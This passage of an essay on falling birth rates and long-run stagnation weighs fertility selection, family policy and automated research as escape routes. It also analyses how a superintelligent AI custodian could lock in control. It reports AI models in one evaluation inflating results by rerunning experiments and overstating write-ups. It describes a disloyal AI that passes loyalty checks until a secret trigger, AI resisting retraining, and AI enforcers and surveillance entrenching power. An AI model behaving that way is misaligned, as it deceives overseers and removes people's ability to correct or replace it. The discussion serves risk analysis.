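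Collins and Page keep the UN's method for countries where fertility is still falling. For countries that have completed the fall, the UN assumes that fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. They replace this with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait changes under selection:

Δ*f* = (*h*²/*g*)(θ − *f*).

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is heritability, *g* is the number of five-year steps in a generation, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child comes from. If one family has one child and another has three, the average family has two children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.5, because three of the four children live in the larger one. The gap between the two averages measures how strongly selection favors large families.

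If the heritability of fertility is 0.3 and a generation lasts six time steps, the median projection for world fertility in 2095–2100 is 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 without heritability. The projected world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. In Europe, fertility rises to 2.46 instead of 1.83.

The projected recovery depends heavily on the assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of independent random events. In that case θ always equals *f* + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its level, and a country at 1.5 gets back to 2.1 in sixty years. Robert VerBruggen, in *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* (Institute for Family Studies), regrets that the projection doesn't use the actual distributions, though he notes research showing that the Poisson pattern fits well.

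The bigger problem is that the equation leaves out how many children people want on average. Arenberg and colleagues object that it therefore makes fertility rise continually once a country has completed its decline, which did not happen in developed countries over the past half century. Data since 2019 have also gone against the forecast. Hanson reads the projection as showing fertility rising again only from around 2060, but world fertility is already down to 2.2 children per woman. The UN has also lowered its population forecast for 2100 to 10.2 billion, so seven years of disappointing birth data have removed about as many people from the projection as heritability had added. That error comes mostly from the UN's part of the model, but it suggests that the genetic effect is weak compared with the changes it has to overcome. Since 1950, world fertility has fallen by about 1.1 children per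 thirty-year generation, nearly four times the rate at which selection is supposed to raise it.

Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or lifestyles will lower fertility further. They partly defend this assumption by arguing that people in rich countries already control their fertility almost completely and women there work nearly as much as men, so any new pressure would have to take a form to which large families haven't already adapted. This argument has some force, because fertility already near one child per woman can't keep falling by a child per generation, while selection can keep raising it a little each generation.

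### The cultural version

Children also learn how large a family should be, both from their parents and from other people. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) model both influences in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. In their model, people inherit a preference for a small or large family from their parents, but they can only adopt a lifestyle they have seen someone live. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that 80 percent of people in the simulations prefer low fertility at the start, but they have large families as long as nobody around them lives differently. Once a few people adopt the low-fertility lifestyle, it spreads quickly and birth rates collapse. The minority who want many children even when they can see the alternative then outbreed everyone else, and fertility recovers.

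The recovery fails if new lifestyles that favor small families keep appearing fast enough. Each one attracts some of the people whose parents resisted the last, so selection has to start over. A stagnant society might invent fewer lifestyles as well as fewer machines, in which case a long standstill could help fertility recover. But lifestyles are much easier to invent than machines, and a shrinking society could keep producing them. Arenberg and colleagues raise a separate difficulty. In the first version of Kolk's model, the high-fertility type takes over completely, but the modeler chooses how large its families are. If that size is below replacement, this type dies out too.

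In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) are more optimistic. They use Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's model, in which parents try to pass on their identity, and children who don't adopt it take one from the wider society. Galiani and Sosa also let parents choose how many children to have, and they fit the model to American and world data. Groups with both high fertility and high retention become a larger share of the population and eventually make the total grow. Over ten simulated generations, the world becomes more religious and Islam becomes the largest tradition. Galiani and Sosa conclude that extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country.

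A reply on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) notes that in Galiani and Sosa's American results, the population shrinks when they divide it by race but grows when they divide it by religion. The blogger argues that regrouping the same people shouldn't create or destroy growth. That isn't quite right, because ignoring groups can hide growth. In the two-group example, projecting the average birth rate forward would wrongly predict endless decline. Dividing by religion may reveal growth that dividing by race hides if families pass on religion and its birth rates more reliably than they pass on the birth rates of a racial group.

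The blogger's second objection is stronger. The racial figures are fertility rates for 2023, after a long decline, while the religious figures count the children of women who have finished having them, which reflects births over the previous twenty years or more. The two simulations start from different birth rates, so part of their disagreement comes from the data rather than the grouping. The religious figures include 3.4 children per woman for Mormons and 2.4 for Muslims. By Arenberg's simpler condition, with replacement at 2.1, Mormons would need to keep about 62 percent of their children to hold their numbers without converts, and Muslims about 88 percent. Younger women may be having fewer children than these figures imply, which would raise the share of children each group would need to keep.

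### Whether high-fertility groups stay that way

Arenberg and colleagues studied birth rates in places where they are still high, using household surveys from 48 mostly developing countries with nearly 45 percent of the world's people and 60 percent of its births. The number of children women had by age thirty fell in all but two countries between those born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s. Postponed births could explain some of this, but the decline also shows up at later ages. In India, fertility fell in all sixteen groups of women they compared, which were divided by region, religion, schooling and whether the women lived in a city or the countryside.

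Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but their completed fertility fell by about the same proportion, roughly 20 percent, between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019, so both fertility and retention were declining. Retention can improve, however. De Civitate's *In The Grim Darkness of the Far Future, Are There Only Mormons?* cites survey figures in which the share of children American evangelicals kept in the faith rose from about 65 percent to 72 percent within a decade. That lowers the family size they need to replace themselves from about 3.2 children to 2.9.

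These surveys give little reason to expect a rebound soon, but they are weaker evidence about whether one will ever come. A fall from five children to three doesn't show where the decline will stop, and averages over groups of many millions can hide the one small exception that would be enough for selection to raise birth rates. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group may yet arise with high enough fertility and few enough people leaving it.

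At least one such group seems to exist already. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, average more than six children per family. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, they grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, although a substantial number leave. Even with these departures, their population grew roughly 3.7-fold every thirty years. If that rate continued, the Amish alone would outnumber today's world population by about 2250. That is unlikely, but they could have far fewer children, or lose far more of them, and still meet the condition.

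Living apart from the wider society only partly protects the Amish from whatever lowers birth rates elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) finds that Amish fertility has fallen about as much as that of Americans in general, from a much higher level, and that the two have tended to rise and fall together. Between the early 1980s and 2000, the Amish rate fell considerably more. As the Amish population grows, land will get scarcer and more members will need to earn a living outside farming, which could weaken their separation further.

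Hanson forecasts that insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews will bring the population back, and he compares them with the fertile Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Yet in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* he doubts that selection is about to reverse the present decline, though he admits it is possible. He says it didn't visibly do so during the centuries when ancient Greece and Rome declined, or during the last few centuries of falling fertility. The two posts conflict less than they seem to, because a group can take over a shrinking population without stopping the decline, as in the last column of the table. The Roman Christians may be an example.

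The ancient cases count more against the cultural version than the genetic one. If the heritability of fertility was near zero until the modern decline, genetic selection could have had little effect in Rome, so its failure there is weak evidence against the genetic version. But ancient parents certainly passed on religion and custom, so cultural selection could have operated. One of the two researchers behind the 2019 forecast replied to Hanson that anyone who expects a permanent decline has to explain how culture could keep counteracting an effect that accumulates with every generation. Kolk's stream of new lifestyles is one possible explanation, but nobody knows whether it could continue for five hundred years. A rebound within this century looks unlikely, but one within the next several centuries is quite plausible, since a single group that kept its birth rate high would be enough.

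### What a rebound would restore

A growing population would remove one cause of undirected stagnation, the shortage of people, but whether progress restarted would depend on what the new people did. Hanson expects insular groups to discard many present-day values and innovations. He also thinks a world with little innovation suits these groups, because they would lose little by resisting innovation.

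In the pessimistic case, only people outside the high-fertility group do research. In the table, the population is back above its original size by the ninth generation, but the number of people outside the group is still only 40 percent of what it was. That number takes until the twelfth generation, another ninety years, to recover, and it recovers only because some of the group's children leave and join the rest of society. If the group kept every child, the total population would pass its starting size by the seventh generation, two generations sooner. By then only 13 people would remain outside the group for every hundred at the start, and their number would keep shrinking. A group that keeps more of its children therefore restores the population faster but may contribute less to research.

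This case is probably too gloomy. A group that makes up most of humanity can't leave engineering and medicine to outsiders, so some of its members would have to learn them, and some of those might do research. But the long schooling might lower the group's birth rate or weaken its hold on its children. Other kinds of selection wouldn't involve insular groups. If the traits that lead people to have more children are mainly genetic, the people who inherit them could live in cities and attend universities like anyone else, although VerBruggen mentions lower educational attainment as one way such genes might work. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect that, within countries, richer and more educated people will have more children than the rest. If their children took after them, selection would favor the families most likely to produce researchers, but so far the two economists expect even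 the richest nations to stay below replacement.

A rebound might also not last. Hanson thinks that if the Amish or Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) replaced everyone else, their culture would probably drift badly too, unless they limited change better than we do. Fertility could then fall again before the population had stayed large long enough to add much to knowledge.

People in the undirected world would have some influence over which kind of rebound they got. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* describes a strategy Hanson has discussed, in which people start new communities that keep most of modern culture but have large families. A few thousand people could try this without a government's help, and if enough of their children stayed, their descendants might eventually restore both the population and the research. Under a custodian that controlled births, they would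 need its permission to try.

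## New institutions and later discoveries as ways out

A society with falling birth rates could recover from stagnation without waiting centuries for high-fertility groups to multiply. Governments can change the institutions that affect births and research, and researchers may discover something that lets progress continue with few people. Either could work even if birth rates never rise by themselves.

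### What governments can buy

Paying parents raises births, but usually not by much. The Canadian province of Quebec paid families for each newborn between 1988 and 1997, eventually offering up to C$8,000 for a third or later child. In *Subsidizing the Stork*, Kevin Milligan (2005) compared births in Quebec with births in the rest of Canada, before and during the scheme and across families of different sizes. He estimated that the payments raised fertility by about 12 percent on average, and by about 25 percent among families who could get the full amount. Few careful studies have found larger effects. Yet a country with 1.4 children per woman would reach only 1.75 with a 25 percent rise, and would need a 50 percent rise to reach replacement.

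Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, studied a payment of €2,500 per birth that Spain introduced in 2007 and later abolished. Births rose by about 3 percent when the payment began and fell by about 6 percent when it ended. With a 3 percent rise, the government paid about 34 families for each additional birth, or around €86,000 per extra child.

A payment of a few thousand euros covers only a small part of what parents give up to raise a child, and much of the rest is time and lost earnings. Some parents respond by having a planned child sooner, which raises the yearly birth rate without making families larger. Hungary spends about 5 percent of national income on families, according to its government. Its fertility rate rose from about 1.2 births per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, then fell to about 1.4 by 2024. Without a comparison group, nobody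 can tell how much of the rise or the fall the policies caused, but earlier births would produce a temporary rise like this one.

These results come from fairly modest payments, so they are weak evidence about what a society could achieve by spending a fifth of its income on children. They do suggest that the cost would be very high, and voters would have to keep paying it for generations.

### More researchers from the same population

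The room to expand research is more obvious. Jones, whom Karnofsky quotes in *One Cold Link*, says the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. Women were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to economic growth over the next century, leaving incomes about 35 percent higher by the end. Billions of people in China, India and elsewhere have also had little chance to become inventors.

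Such changes have recently mattered more than population growth. By Jones's accounting, American incomes grew 2 percent a year, and population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research. But a share can't rise above 100 percent, so gains of this kind eventually run out.

Jones's equations give a rough estimate of how much reform could achieve in a stagnant world. Suppose that only researchers find new ideas, and that a society at the threshold where his planner gives up on growth multiplies the number of researchers by ten. With his main numbers, annual productivity growth jumps from about 0.1 percent to 0.55 percent. The increase is less than tenfold because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If the population keeps shrinking by half a percent a year, income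 still approaches a ceiling, but one about twice the current level instead of 23 percent above it. About three-quarters of the gain arrives within three centuries. Reform would therefore not end the stagnation permanently, but it would give fertility or technology a long time to change.

Governments could also try to get more from each researcher. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, attributes falling research productivity partly to an aging research workforce and a growing aversion to risk. A funding agency could address both, for example by reserving money for young scientists and for projects with a high risk of failure. He also blames the longer training needed to reach the frontier and the larger teams needed to work there. Those burdens grow as knowledge accumulates, so new grant rules could ease them but not remove them. Kenny mainly recommends reducing discrimination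 in who gets to innovate, though he still expects the growth of living standards to slow eventually.

### Many separate attempts

No one knows which policies would work, so it helps to have many governments trying different ones. If a hundred countries each had an independent 1 percent chance per century of finding a successful policy, the chance that at least one would find it within a century would be 63 percent. Others could then copy it. If all hundred followed the same advice and succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 1 percent. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more broadly that people who worry about the far future should think more about choosing good institutions and less about imagining ideal outcomes.

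Real countries are much less independent than the first calculation assumes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, model the birth rates of 236 countries and territories with a single common factor, which peaked in 1978. In an interview in The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson describes a shift from hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures to nation-states and then to one world monoculture. He probably overstates the uniformity, since fertility in Chad is still six children per woman. But if educated people everywhere want similar careers and similar families, a hundred governments may be running only a handful of different experiments. A family policy is also harder to copy than a tractor, because parents elsewhere may not respond in the same way.

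Hanson also warns that a long standstill might destroy the freedom to experiment. In *stasis is illiberal*, he argues that elites gain from suppressing rivals in government, commerce, religion and education, but hold back partly because societies that stifle competition fall behind those that innovate. Once innovation stops, elites have less to fear, so he predicts more censorship, stronger state ideologies and more regulation that protects established firms. He notes that ancient Greece and Rome became less liberal as they declined, and that declining Chinese empires seem to have done so on average. He also cites Benjamin Friedman's finding that rising living standards tend to foster tolerance and democracy, although Friedman explains this by individual psychology rather than competition between societies.

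A reader objected that freedom probably causes innovation more than innovation causes freedom, and that small Nordic countries are very liberal although they innovate far less in total than the Soviet Union did. The Nordic example is a fairly weak objection, because Iceland can adopt inventions from the whole world and would fall behind if it refused to, whereas in a worldwide standstill there would be little to adopt. The objection about causes is harder to answer, since a few declining empires also had wars and failing finances, which could have made them less liberal anyway.

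Even if Hanson is right, the process could reverse. A state that found a way to grow again would give its neighbors a reason to compete again. Liberal institutions and rapid innovation have arisen once in a mostly illiberal world, although that took thousands of years and the population was growing. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to lower the estimated recovery rate, but not to zero.

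### How automated research breaks the link with population

Family policy and research reform both work within the limits of a human workforce. Automated research could remove those limits. In Jones's equation, with λ = 1, knowledge *A* grows at a rate proportional to *N / A^β*, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Now let machines do a share α of research, and let the number of machines rise in step with total output, *AN*. Research effort becomes (*AN*)^α *N*^(1−α), which simplifies to *A^α N*. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to

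*N / A^(β−α)*.

Automation has the same effect as slowing the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Better technology yields more output, which can be used to build more machines, which produce more ideas. In another passage that Karnofsky quotes, Jones notes that growth in such a model becomes explosive if α reaches β.

But α cannot exceed 1, and the estimates Jones relies on put β at about 3. Automating research alone would not be enough, because people would still have to produce the machines. If machines do all the research, by the same arithmetic they must also do about two-thirds of production before the feedback cancels the growing difficulty of ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* reports a similar figure from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who find accelerating growth at values as low as 0.68. A shrinking population needs somewhat more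 automation than that, because its contribution keeps falling. If machines do everything, including building more machines, *N* drops out of the equation and progress no longer depends on births.

Naudé simulated whether AI could counter the Empty Planet and concluded that explosive growth is not imminent and requires very specific, perhaps unlikely, conditions. But recovery requires much less growth than that. A society would no longer be stagnant if machines kept knowledge growing at 1 percent a year.

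### Where automated research stands in late 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled human and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent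 in every variation. The task lengths themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Work inside companies is messier than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. Models also do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

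The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Each had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. Newer models that seemed to have memorized the published method still didn't match it. The test covered only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

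AI can speed up research well before it replaces researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already blocks such gains, but he thinks a shortage could still block them later.

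Most of this evidence concerns software and AI research, and discoveries in medicine or materials also need slow physical experiments. But demographic change is slow too. Jones's threshold is more than two centuries away on his main numbers, so automated research could take a hundred years longer than its enthusiasts expect and still arrive in time.

If the undirected world is stagnant in 2500, automated research must have failed, or people must have banned it or lost the ability to build it. AI is therefore less likely to rescue that world than to prevent stagnation from today's starting point. The chance of rescue also depends on which of these happened, because a later government could repeal a ban but couldn't remove a technical limit.

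### Whether a shortage of workers brings more ideas

Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries with lower birth rates later had faster growth per working-age adult, which suggests that a shrinking society might automate without anyone planning it. Growth rates can't settle this, because countries share ideas, but the researchers also found that countries and American regions with lower birth rates produced more labor-saving patents. The countries also had faster productivity growth. The researchers cite another study, which found that French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labor-saving technology.

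This evidence has limited bearing on global idea production. Labor-saving patents may have increased because inventors switched from other problems, with no increase in total invention. In the theory behind the result, scarce labor encourages technology that replaces workers but discourages technology that makes them more useful. O'Sullivan's favorable account of the paper, *Two prominent economists talk up population decline*, quotes the economists' admission that their evidence for the role of technology is only indirect.

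A bigger difficulty is that the effect looks more like a one-time gain, spread over several decades, than a lasting source of growth. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute it to changes in the ratio of older to younger workers, and that ratio stabilizes if a population shrinks at a constant rate for long enough. Firms would then have adapted to the shortage, and the extra push might end while the number of potential inventors kept falling.

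A shortage of young researchers caused by low birth rates could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment. It would make automating research more profitable, just as a shortage of farmhands makes it more profitable to buy a harvester. If research were automated, progress would no longer depend on birth rates.

### The way out that could lead to a custodian

Advanced AI is therefore the strongest way now in sight to escape stagnation caused by falling birth rates. Family policy has rarely come close to restoring replacement fertility, and research reform raises the limit on progress without removing it. But AI could also produce a custodian that enforces stagnation. Progress stops depending on population when machines can do research, run industry and build more machines without human help. Human labor is then no longer necessary, and people lose one of their main sources of bargaining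 power.

Not every use of AI carries this danger. A program that designs medicines under human direction cannot govern anyone, and many such programs could help a smaller research workforce accomplish much more. The danger comes mainly from automation extensive enough to end the dependence on births altogether. It would be greater if Hanson is right about stagnant societies, because an elite that wanted to suppress its rivals could use the same systems to make its position permanent.

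Suppose, for illustration, that a stagnant society without AI has a 2 percent chance of recovering in each century. Trying to automate research adds 8 percentage points to that chance, but also creates a 2 percent chance per century that a custodian takes over. Without AI, half of such societies would recover within about 3,400 years. If they tried to automate research, half would have either recovered or fallen under a custodian within about 540 years, and one in six would end up under a custodian. A society that could safely wait might reasonably decide not to take that risk, but one whose population halves every 140 years can't wait 3,400 years.

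### How independent the routes are

Counting selection for high fertility, there are four escape routes. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of success per century. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18.5 percent in the first century and 87 percent over ten centuries. Now suppose there is an even chance that a common obstacle permanently blocks all four, and that otherwise each has a 10 percent chance per century. Each route's average chance in the first century is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17 percent in the first century and only 49 percent over ten. A common obstacle can therefore barely change the odds at first and still halve the long-run chance of recovery.

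Family policy, research reform and AI all need governments that permit experiments and taxpayers or investors who will fund them. An illiberal turn, or a widespread belief that growth isn't worth the trouble, could weaken all three at once. AI also depends on advanced chips, whose factories need thousands of specialists and large markets, so a much smaller population might lose the ability to build AI. A similar loss of skills would also hurt research reform.

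Selection depends least on these conditions. The Amish grew without subsidies or advanced research, and Hanson thinks insular groups would do well in a static world. An illiberal society could persecute such groups, but otherwise the conditions that hurt the other three routes might not hurt selection and could even help it. All four routes are therefore less likely to fail together than if they depended on the same institutions. They perhaps amount to about two independent routes, since three depend on free and wealthy institutions and the fourth depends on unusually fertile families.

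## How a superintelligent custodian could block each way out

A custodian could deliberately block every way out of stagnation caused by low birth rates, while an accident is unlikely to block them all because they depend on different things. More births, better research institutions and automated research would each restart progress by producing new ideas that people then put to use. A custodian that controlled which ideas people put to use could leave births, institutions and research largely alone.

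A superintelligent AI with overwhelming power could presumably block every way out of stagnation for a decade. It is less obvious that it could do so for many thousands of years, longer than any human government has lasted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that it could, explaining how an institution run by AI might preserve its goals, carry them out and defend itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

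### Storing a goal without loss

A human ruler who wants to control the distant future has to rely on written laws and successors, and both are unreliable. People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about a dilemma that new technology raises. An institution run by AI could instead store its goal as a working mind. This mind could spend years discussing borderline cases with the founders, and the institution could restart it in its original state whenever a new case came up.

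Digital copying could keep such a mind intact. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of getting a given bit (a single 0 or 1) wrong. A majority vote among three copies would then be wrong about once in 3,400 votes, and a vote among nine would be wrong about once in 80 million. An institution that regularly compared its copies and repaired any that differed could keep them identical for as long as it could replace its hardware.

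If one earthquake can destroy all nine copies, their errors are no longer independent, so the copies have to be far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them all. Even a supervolcano might not do so, because its main global danger is dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this part of their argument as solid.

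### Enforcement without human supporters

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, keep records and collect taxes, and those people have wishes of their own. AI could do all of this work. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AI to make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build military and police robots that obey the same rules. It would also store copies of the AI in many places and, as the working AIs learned and changed, reload the original to check that they were still loyal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. In another example, Stalin uploads his mind, and copies of him fill the Politburo, the police and the army.

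A custodian could also come from an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely, even if every party came to regret them. Governments that feared new weapons might agree to build an AI to stop research into them, and later find that they couldn't call it off.

These schemes require solving the alignment problem, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version. The institution would need only AI of human ability, might need only a rough match to the intended goals, and could use slow and expensive methods because no competitor would be rushing it.

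They don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI had seized power for itself. A custodian that had done so wouldn't have to satisfy any human designer, but it would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a successor. It could avoid this problem by using exact copies of itself, so a custodian that didn't try to improve itself would have an easier task than one that did.

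### Checks against drift

Error correction protects stored data, but it doesn't stop an AI from changing its goals as it learns. Human values seem to be bound up with habits and intuitions, all of which experience can alter, and an AI's values might be similar. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions. An institution could reset its AIs to a tested state often. For a momentous decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agreed. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and transparency tools might reveal a system's goals from its internal computations.

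A disloyal AI could pass all these checks by behaving well until it receives a signal that the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factor. The institution could supervise any AI that receives such a signal, or examine its internal workings beforehand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift in practice. But they are less certain about this part of their argument, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

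Work on present-day AI gives some reason for doubt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the best-scoring one if it seems to beat the current version. Even if every proposed change is slightly harmful, some will pass by luck, so true performance falls while each accepted change looks like an improvement. Longer tests reduce this risk, but trying more candidates increases it. The analysis concerns skill rather than goals, but a custodian that tested its successors for loyalty could likewise accept a less loyal one that scored well by luck.

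*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that an AI's goals might become fixed instead. It predicts that AI systems abruptly become harder to steer as they grow more competent and more aware of their situation. The paper proposes ways to test this prediction, but the prediction is not established. Even if the hypothesis is right, a system that resists retraining by others might still change slowly through its own learning.

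Stagnation would make all of this easier for a custodian. In a world that never changes, it would meet few situations that its original goals didn't cover, so it would have little new to learn. It would also have no new AI designs to check. Testing is hardest when the tested system is more capable than the testers, and this never happens if the institution stops improving its AI. Stagnation would also keep people from inventing new weapons or new ways to hide.

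A custodian that stopped progress too early might itself be unable to leave Earth before the aging sun makes the planet uninhabitable, one or two billion years from now. It could freeze human society and continue its own research, but learning new things would bring back the risk of drift.

### Why past regimes fell

Past regimes have been far less stable than this, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why they may be a poor guide to how long a custodian could last. Regimes have often collapsed because of foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and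 happier. If a custodian ruled the whole earth, there would be no other countries to invade it or to make its subjects lose faith by being richer.

A leader's death can also change a regime, because the successor may want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI doesn't age, and assassins can't kill it if it has enough copies. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. Immortality by itself would therefore add little to a regime's stability, but it would matter much more for a regime that had already dealt with the other threats.

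New technology can change which values succeed. Farming brought larger groups together and favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A custodian that prevented new inventions would also prevent the changes in values they might cause.

Rebellions succeed only if the regime's own supporters join in or stand aside, or if the rebels are strong enough to win without that help. AI soldiers and police that stayed loyal would prevent such defections, and a large enough advantage in force would let the custodian defeat any rebels. A general strike would also fail, because the custodian wouldn't need human labor.

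The list covers only threats that human regimes have faced. A worldwide AI regime might have new weaknesses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about its defenses. A hack that would do limited damage among many independent states might be disastrous for a single system that runs everything.

A custodian wouldn't need perfect defenses from the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years at first, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each period carried a 10 percent risk of collapse, the government would have about a 17 percent chance of lasting a million years, because the periods double in length and it would need to survive only seventeen of them. If better methods reduced the risk each time, its chances would be much higher.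 The recovery rate could therefore be highest soon after a custodian took over and fall from then on.

### How little a custodian would need to forbid

A custodian could afford to watch everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting computing power similar to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and three more decades at that rate would bring the cost down to about $400 a year.

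They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. A dominant institution would have to keep others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control, where they could build a rival civilization. It might also have to ban AI better than its own. It could probably ignore dissent, because dissenters would have no means of removing it.

This short list is enough for keeping power, but it doesn't obviously produce stagnation, because people could still invent better crops, medicines and bridges. But a custodian that planned for a million years might add many more items to the list. A technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of producing a serious threat has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one over a million years. A very cautious custodian planning that far ahead could see most of biology, energy research and computing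 as too dangerous to allow.

### Births, institutions and discoveries under a custodian

A custodian could stop a rebound in births by limiting family size, but it might not need to if it suppressed new ideas. The Amish could then repopulate the earth without restarting progress. The custodian might even welcome them, since Hanson expects insular groups to resist innovation. A modern community with large families would be more of a problem because its children might become researchers, but the custodian could let them grow up and then prevent their research. A more intrusive custodian might choose the preferences of biological offspring, using technology that MacAskill expects. Children would then no longer inherit their parents' desire for large families, so selection for large families would stop.

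In the undirected world, governments can try different policies and copy whatever works. A custodian could allow all these experiments and stop only those that worked. It wouldn't have to predict which policies would succeed, as long as it noticed each success before other governments copied it. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a regime able to prevent revolutions could still let people change the system by voting. A custodian could therefore hold honest elections on taxes, schools and local laws, and exclude only the few decisions that might end the stagnation.

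A custodian would have more reason to block automated research than any other way out, because an AI that could restart progress could also become a rival. Blocking it would be fairly easy, since the advanced chips it needs come from large factories that are hard to hide.

In Jones's model, the progress of a constant population eventually becomes extremely slow, and a shrinking population never gets past its ceiling. A custodian that banned advanced AI and prevented sustained population growth could therefore produce something close to stagnation without shutting any human laboratories. People might not know that the stagnation was enforced, because they would see too few researchers working on very hard problems, just as people in the undirected world do. They would learn the difference only when they tried to automate the research.

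### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that such stability is feasible. They are less sure of it over billions or trillions of years, when an institution would have to travel through space and might meet aliens or unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider the case robust enough to support a probability of at least 20 percent.

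They also give a general reason to expect some kind of lasting stability. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky (2021) argues similarly in *Weak point in "most important century"* that societies that oppose lock-in keep getting chances to change their minds, while a few years under a government that favors it could be enough to make it permanent. But many stable states are possible, and most don't involve a custodian that stops progress. For example, a society might make free elections permanent.

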